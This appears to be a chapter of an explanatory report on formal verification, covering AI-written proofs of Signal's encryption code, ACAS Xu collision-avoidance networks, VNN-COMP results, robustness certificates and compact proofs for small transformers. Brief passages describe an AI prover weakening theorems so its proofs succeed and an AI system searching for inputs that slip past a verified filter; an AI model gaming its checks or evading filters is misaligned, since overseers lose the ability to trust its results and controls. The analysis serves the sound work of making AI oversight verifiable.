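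Even a complete set of no-crash proofs would miss logic bugs, in which a program breaks the rules it should follow but keeps running. For example, an access-control program can grant an AI agent the wrong permission without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to state what the program should do. Claude proved a property of this kind when it showed that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, but in that case there was already a published standard for the data format.

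### Signal's encryption code

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The project aimed to prove that a program keeps messages secret, which is a much richer property than not crashing. Its AI agents wrote their proofs in Lean and verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

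A protocol is a design that specifies which keys to combine and which messages to send. Proving properties of protocol designs is an established field, but a programmer can still make a mistake when implementing a sound design. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs concern a small command-line program linked to libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. The researchers compiled the program for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use.

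The program sets up a session between two people, using a method called PQXDH, and exchanges messages. If Alice wants to write to Bob while he is offline, she fetches public keys that he has left on Signal's server and uses them to compute a shared secret in two ways. One uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, and the other uses a newer method that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. The session key depends on both, so an attacker has to defeat both.

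After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. Each new message key comes from a one-way function, and the phone deletes the old one. An attacker who seizes the phone therefore cannot recover the keys for earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. The two phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets as they exchange messages. This provides post-compromise security, which means that an attacker who copied the keys but no longer has access to the phone soon can't read new messages.

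DeepMind proved message confidentiality, authenticity (a message comes from its apparent sender), forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers without a quantum computer. A separate proof shows that the session setup stays secret even if an attacker records the traffic today and tries to decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. That proof does not cover the messages sent after the setup.

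The proofs cover only part of libsignal and exclude key generation. If a faulty random-number generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read every message, even though the theorems would still hold.

### What "perfect cryptography" assumes

DeepMind used two kinds of cryptographic proof, which make different assumptions about the attacker. The quantum result is a symbolic proof, which treats the cryptography as perfect. In a symbolic model, the attacker controls the network and can intercept, change, replay or invent messages, but can decrypt a message only with the exact key. The model has no rule that lets the attacker guess a key, learn part of it or exploit a mathematical weakness in the encryption.

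Researchers usually represent a quantum attacker in a symbolic model by adding a rule that lets the attacker break the elliptic-curve part of the protocol. They still treat the quantum-resistant part as unbreakable. A symbolic proof can then show that the protocol combines its components safely, but not that the components themselves are secure.

The other properties have computational proofs, which are more realistic. They treat keys and messages as strings of bits, and the attacker as any program that finishes in a feasible time. The proof shows that any attacker with more than a negligible chance of breaking the protocol could be turned into a method for breaking one of the underlying algorithms. Nobody has proved that these algorithms are unbreakable, so the result depends on the assumption that they are secure.

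The two assumptions fail in different circumstances. If a mathematician found a fast attack on elliptic curves, the computational theorems would remain valid but would no longer guarantee security in practice. The symbolic quantum theorem would be less affected, because it already assumes an attacker who can normally break elliptic curves.

### How much people had to check

DeepMind has given two sizes for the proof. The summary by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives over three million lines, while the technical paper, according to EconoTimes, says the agents generated about 6.5 million. The smaller figure may cover only part of the output, such as the proofs for the main theorems, or come from an earlier stage of the work. The paper's figure is more specific and is the better one to use for the whole output.

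The strength of the guarantee depends on about 26,000 lines that the Lean kernel cannot check for accuracy, rather than on either number. These lines define the security properties and describe how AArch64 instructions behave. They are 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times as long as the seL4 kernel. An error in them could make a theorem irrelevant to Signal without making it false.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The whole process took four weeks, while DeepMind says this kind of task used to take expert teams years. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the code. Feedback on a method is weaker evidence than an independent audit of the 26,000 lines, but others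 can now do that audit because DeepMind has released its materials. When agents choose the code that people review, a person may never look at a mistake the agents missed.

DeepMind tested its specification by reintroducing two bugs, which Signal had already fixed, into test copies of the program. In each case the agents proved that the copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the copy secure, which could mean only that the agents weren't good enough. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test shows that the specification is not so loose that any program would satisfy it.

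### When AI also writes the specification

Both projects limited the AI system's choice of what to prove. Anthropic and Theorem generated their theorems from tests that developers had written, and DeepMind relied on experts. Many programmers now ask an AI model to write the formal model, the specification and the proof together. Tolmach and Klaus describe how, in September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes.

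This is a good way to find bugs, because a programmer can run the real program to check whether a reported bug is there. If the AI model misinterpreted the code, the only result is a false alarm. A proof that no bugs exist can't be checked this way. If the formal model differs from the code, the proof can succeed even though the code has a bug.

Such differences are common. The first section's figure of 46% agreement with real code comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark that asks AI models to describe real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many interacting parts. When asked to describe Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, Claude produced essentially the textbook algorithm from the appendix of the original research paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In a description of a similar system, ZooKeeper,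 the AI model stored votes in a set, which kept outdated votes alongside new ones, while the real code overwrites each outdated vote.

Errors in the theorem itself can be even harder to spot. In the first section's example, a tool made a false step about 3^x = 5 provable by silently declaring x a natural number. That example comes from FaithformBench, a benchmark for tools that translate informal mathematics into Lean. Every specially trained translator tested on it silently corrected some false statements. The translators that did best on correct statements did this most often, perhaps because training on true statements teaches a tool to produce something provable.

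Tolmach and Klaus cite two further measurements. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so nearly a third of the accepted statements meant something different from what the author intended. Another study looked at specifications that AI models wrote for Verus, the tool that Amazon uses on Rust code. Some specifications left out necessary assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. AI models that the researchers used to judge the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

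Better AI models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded when a proof succeeds has an incentive to weaken the theorem. A proof checker cannot detect this, because the weaker theorem is true.

### What "formally verified" now means

Kleppmann (December 2025) foresaw much of this in *Prediction*. He expected AI to make proofs easy enough to produce for mainstream use, leaving the specification as the difficult part. He also argued that AI models suit this work because the checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if the models make things up. That confidence in checkers now looks a little too strong, since two of them accepted the false Collatz disproof in July 2026. His forecast about specifications has held up better. Less than a year later, Lim and colleagues wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding proofs to deciding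 what to prove.

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been verified and what the proof assumes. He argues that the phrase used to be safer because proofs were rare and expensive. Researchers who spent years on one had their reputations at stake, other experts reviewed the work, and further projects built on it. Even then, the verified systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is far too much for experts to review in the old way.

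A dispute over SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, shows the problem in practice. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a joint effort to verify the correctness of all its "core chips", which are parts of a mathematical circuit, not physical chips. After a bug came to light in the system, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it, though a reader of the announcement could easily have expected more.

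Keles also doubts that all software can be formally verified. A database's correct behavior has a fairly simple mathematical description, but what a user interface should do depends on taste and on what people ask for, so there is no general definition of correctness to verify it against.

Defenders of AI-written proofs can accept most of this and still reply that a specification is much easier to check than the program and proof behind it, because reviewers can read it if it is short. Lim and colleagues inspected all 29 of their AI-written harnesses by hand, compared them with each library's documentation and did not have to rewrite any. But they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two major encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness covering them would have been too large to review properly.

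Engineers can also test specifications, as they test programs. They can plant a known fault and check whether the proof still succeeds, as DeepMind did with Signal's old bugs. This method would expose the faulty specification c ≤ 200 for the 200-kilobyte counter, because a program that never updates c would pass. Engineers can also have the prover try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions alone. It would immediately find one in the assumption that 3^x = 5 for some natural number x, which would show that the theorem has no content.

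Tolmach and Klaus recommend checking the formal model by running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They also prefer to have the model produced by a fixed translation tool rather than an AI system. If the tool misreads a feature of the language, engineers can correct the rule once and repair every model that depends on it, whereas an AI system may make a different mistake each time.

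Checking the models is more worthwhile because they can be reused. All 239 theorems about open-source libraries share the same models of RISC-V and Linux, so an error in those models could undermine all of the theorems. A month of expert review of the models therefore improves 239 guarantees, and later projects can start from the corrected version. The AArch64 model from the Signal project could also be reused for other phone programs.

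These replies are most convincing for programs with a small, stable job, and several limits that people want to place on AI systems fit that description. The rule that outgoing data must never total more than 200 kilobytes is a single inequality, which an engineer can read in a minute and test against a dozen deliberately broken filters. The rule that an AI agent may take only permitted actions needs a longer specification, because someone has to list the files, accounts and tools each task requires and keep the list correct as the work changes.

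## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A neural network's weights come from training, whereas people wrote seL4, the open-source libraries and Signal's encryption code. Researchers can still prove properties of a network if it is small enough. Their standard test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

All large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a precomputed table. The table for the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, exceeds 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft electronics. Its developers therefore built a prototype in which neural networks reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and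 colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out a faulty advisory from a network, because its inputs vary continuously.

### Five inputs, five advisories and a safety rule

Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, the other aircraft nearby:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
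- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured in the same way
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Two further quantities determine which network runs. The time until the aircraft are too close in height has nine settings from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory has five possible values. Each combination has its own network, so there are 45 networks.

Each network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

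Each network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. A unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. A unit is active if the input to ReLU is positive and inactive if it is negative.

One safety rule, φ3, requires that the system never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. If s_clear is the score for "clear of conflict" and s_1 to s_4 are the scores for the four turns, the rule is:

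> If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then min(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4) < s_clear.

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. Engineers can write this rule because each input is a physical quantity. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for a camera image, because no formula defines which pixel values show an approaching aircraft.

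### Proving a bound by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units. Its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

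Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves this:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.5 always holds.

Bound propagation passes such bounds through a network layer by layer. In branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds this way, splits the problem if the bounds are too loose, and repeats the process on each part. It can drop a part once the bounds there prove the property. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it stops and reports that input as a counterexample. For the false property y ≤ 0.8, it could report x = 1.

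A unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n undecided units have up to 2^n combinations of cases. The two units in the example have four, although splitting at x = 0 decides both. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, so the best current tools use straight lines instead of fixed intervals. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1 without any split. The lines are still loose in places. At x = 0, the first line has the value 1/2 while ReLU(x) is 0. In a deep network these errors accumulate from layer to layer, so verifiers still need to split.

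### How Reluplex searched for violations

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which finds values satisfying a set of linear equations and bounds, or shows that none exist. A ReLU network would be a set of linear equations if one knew which units were active. Like other SMT solvers, Reluplex searches for a violation of the property, which for φ3 is an input in the stated range that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

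The algorithm treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily be inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with the same two-unit network as above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The units' inputs are a = x and b = −x, their outputs are p and q, and the network's output is y = p + q.

1. All values start at 0. Since y is too low, the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
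2. Now y no longer equals p + q, so it raises p to 0.5.
3. Now p no longer equals ReLU(a), so it raises a to 0.5.
4. Now a no longer equals x, so it sets x to 0.5. This makes b = −0.5, which fits q = 0.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The algorithm found it without splitting on either unit.

On larger networks, Reluplex splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. It also tightens bounds as it goes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds made it unnecessary to split on the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three within the four-hour limit.

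### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and the resulting output. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. Here, checking whether a proposed input violates a property only requires running the network on it.

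To show that finding one is hard, the proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU unit can then evaluate the clause:

> clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

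If at least one part is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause equals 1. If all three are false, the clause equals 0. A formula with n clauses therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the clause values add up to n. (Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1.)

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists. However, the result concerns the worst case, and the networks engineers want to verify may be much easier.

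### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, several of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| φ2: in the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
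| φ3: never "clear" if the intruder is close, ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| φ4: never "clear" if the intruder is close, ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| φ7: no strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | Timed out | – |
| φ8: if they are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
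| φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10: the right advisory in four specific situations | 4 | All proved | 89 hours |

Reluplex refuted φ8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining the network.

The 35 refutations of φ2 arose because φ2 was stricter than the researchers wanted. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may favour continuing a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.

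### From hours to seconds

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. There were more questions than in 2017 because the competition checks φ2, φ3 and φ4 on all 45 networks, including 15 cases that Katz and colleagues had left out.

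PyRAT, one of the three tools, needed less than three seconds per network for φ1, excluding startup time. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on each of the 41 networks it finished. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, as PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU.

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and uses a GPU to work on many branches at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) noted that the best tools were converging on this approach. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Claude write the code, came second in 2026. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

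In that part, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The figure is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. Results varied widely between tests:

| Test | Weights per network | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
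| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table is not the hardest to verify, because difficulty depends mainly on how many units are undecided, and that depends on how far the inputs can vary. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel can change, which leaves most units decided.

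The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, yet no tool proved any property of them. They use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, so a small uncertainty near the jump becomes a large one. This probably explains why the bounds were too loose. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests, left out images that straight-line bounds alone could verify, so the rates on those tests understate what the tools can do on typical images.

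The tools can solve small instances even though the problem is NP-complete. In one test of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, four tools solved every instance.

### Robustness certificates

Most of the image questions concern local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from x's by at most δ. A proof of this is a robustness certificate for x.

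Proof time rises steeply with δ. At one point in the input space of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another point, it proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only on small networks.

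Special training can make a network easier to certify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled about 57% correctly, and 35% were certified for changes of that size. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but without such guarantees.

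A certificate also covers only the changes that its specification describes. A proof that a traffic-sign network is unaffected by small changes in colour does not cover fog, a sticker on the sign, or a type of sign missing from the training data. Some tests use more realistic changes, but still within narrow limits. In one, the camera turns slightly or moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network slants handwritten digits, and the proof covers only the slants that this network can produce.

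The sentence classifiers are closer to a limit on an AI system. Some detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the rest detect medical questions. The proposal for this test suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. A language model first turns each sentence into a point, a list of 30 numbers, which the small classifier then labels. The property requires the classifier to give the correct label to every point in the smallest box containing the points for generated rephrasings of a given sentence.

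The tools refuted 662 of these 1,080 properties and proved 418. A refutation may not reveal a sentence that the filter misclassifies, because most points in a box correspond to no sentence. A proof does not cover rephrasings whose points fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

### Rounding and wrong verdicts

Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but a chip rounds the result of each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different scores from the same network.

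The 2025 competition ran into this problem when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, an input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not ensure that they hold on every machine. An engineer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a stronger property, such as that another advisory beats "clear of conflict" by more than the largest possible rounding error.

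Rounding errors in a verifier's own arithmetic can also make its results wrong. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact ones would have been at least ten times slower. It monitored the accumulated error, but the paper states that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main part that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers deduct 150 points for an error and award 10 for a correct answer. A false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so some tests contain hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance.

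The competition requires only a verdict, not a proof that a small kernel could check, as in Lean or Isabelle. Anyone who relies on the verdict therefore has to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### From a safe network to a safe aircraft

A proof of φ3 does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The rule applies when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. An immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Its safety depends on earlier advisories, which φ3 does not cover, as well as on accurate sensors and how the intruder moves. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the advisories prevent collisions to future work.

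Closed-loop verification addresses this by modelling the network and the vehicle together. Suppose the two-unit network from the worked example controls a cart that must stay between −1 and 1 on a track. Each second the network reads the position x and computes y, and the cart moves to y − 0.5. If x is between −1 and 1, then y is between 0 and 1, so the new position is between −0.5 and 0.5. "The cart is between −1 and 1" is therefore an invariant, so a cart that starts in this range stays in it. The looser bound y ≤ 2 would show only that the new position is at most 1.5, and the proof would fail.

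For real vehicles it can be hard to find an invariant, so many tools compute all the states that the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each step adds some overestimation, which limits how far ahead the analysis can go. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* reports that five tools attempted 12 such problems in a separate competition in 2024, and that some ran up to ten times faster than before.

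VNN-COMP also includes a few control problems. In one test, the property must hold in every state of a bounded system described by two to six numbers, and three tools settled all 12 questions. Another checks whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and two tools settled all 80 questions. However, the drone test replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, because this made the problem easier for verifiers. The proofs apply to that approximation, so any difference between it and the real drone is a model gap.

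Evidence from real vehicles is still scarce. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

If a network is too large for an exact proof, a tool can provide a probabilistic certificate instead. One method, conformal prediction, runs the network on a random sample of inputs, for example 999, and records the highest output. If one more input is drawn in the same way, each of the 1,000 outputs is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the last one exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound does not depend on the network's size or structure.

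Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction for some problems. A third, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards the same points for such answers as for proofs, so some of the properties it counts as verified have not been proved.

A probabilistic certificate is useful if future inputs come from the same source as the samples, as they might for a sensor in familiar conditions. It protects much less against an opponent who chooses the inputs. If a filter fails on one message in a million, random sampling will probably miss the failure, but an attacker, or an AI system trying to get past the filter, can search for that message and send it every time.

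## Small transformers, and why large language models are hard to verify

Large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. They differ from the ACAS Xu networks mainly in their attention layers, which let each position in the text use information from earlier positions. An attention layer scores each of those earlier positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The layer then averages the information at those positions, weighted by their shares.

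In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a transformer's algorithm reduces the computation needed to prove that it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. They tested this on networks with only 8,320 weights, small enough to compare every proof with the network's exact performance.

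### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Each network has a single attention layer, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The networks all learned much the same method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, and they copy whatever they attend to into the output. If the input is 50, 20, 3, 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets 23%, so the network outputs 50. The hardest inputs look like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the 50 gets only 53% because the three 49s together get 47%.

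Gross and colleagues wanted to prove theorems of the form "the network is right on at least a fraction b of all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs". Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never outputs a b higher than the true fraction. The second is a record of running that program on the network's weights. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured proof length in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of the run.

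The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

A proof that needs less computation uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input 50, 10, 30, 20, the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are distractors. A mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. So if the network is right on the inputs that contain only one of the two, such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, it is also right on the mixture. The proof therefore only needs to check the largest number, the last number and one distractor, which gives at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations. For each combination, the proof assumes the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic.

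The sub-cubic proofs avoid even these combinations by relying on the method the model learned. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the proofs can lump them together and assume that the most harmful one is present. The proofs also bound parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes about −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always close to 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives about −10. Moving the average effect of y from the second part into the first avoids most of this looseness.

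| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the bound by 25 points. Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off across the 102 strategies they tried. For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter on networks whose attention more closely matched the pattern they had described. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a vague or wrong explanation yields a weak bound.

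### Why small errors add up

No description of these networks accounts for everything in the weights. The rest looks like noise and has little effect. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position, accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the noise takes whatever values do the most damage.

Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 100.

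Gross and colleagues ran into this even with one layer. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. Simplifying the product introduced only a small error, but when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

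More layers make it worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored, gives the rule for a proof that passes from layer to layer. If ε is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

> K × ε + t

where K is the most by which the next layer can magnify a difference, and t is the new error that the explanation of that layer adds. With K = 2 and t = 0.1 in every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer and about 102 after ten.

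The paper also tries to remove the need for people to write each compact proof by hand for one network and one task. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers with a single list of features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. The team worked with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their bound was informative for a single layer of the type that processes each token separately, but not for the whole model. The bound is loosest where several features act on the same neuron, so the team trained crosscoders to avoid this. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the full description's performance in one layer, up from 10%, though this is not yet a proof about the model.

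### What stands in the way at full size

Large language models are hard to verify for several reasons, and better AI provers would help with some much more than others.

**The number of inputs.** A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need 10^35 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens. This rules out checking every input, but a proof can still cover a huge number of inputs if the prover finds structure to exploit. The proof about the 200-kilobyte counter, for example, covered infinitely many requests. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm for a one-layer transformer that can prove that a chosen string "overwhelms" the network, so that its output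 stays the same whatever text follows, up to a set length. The work grows roughly with the cube of that length, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially.

Bound propagation handles weighted sums well, but attention scores are harder to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent gets a range of −1 to 1. Softmax then makes the tokens' shares of attention depend on one another, because one token's share can grow only if others shrink.

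*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact worst case of this step when each score has its own interval. It also proves that no method can get a tighter bound from those intervals alone. Even so, in a synthetic test the method certified only 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5% with 8, and none with 32 or more. Running it on a faster computer would not change these results. Tighter bounds require a method that tracks how the scores move together, which takes more memory and time. AI could help by inventing such methods, and it has already solved harder mathematical problems.

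The seL4 team could verify its kernel one function at a time because people had designed it in parts and knew what each part was for. Training gives a large language model billions of weights but doesn't organize them into parts with known purposes, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to make up for this by building simpler networks that each imitate one layer, using a few active features with readable labels.

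Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these stand-ins are reliable enough to build proofs on. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the most disruptive swap of one word for a synonym left fewer than half of the 20 strongest features in place. They also proved upper limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates, but these limits were looser in later layers. Attacks showed that the actual difference also grows in later layers, so the verifier alone does not explain the looser limits.

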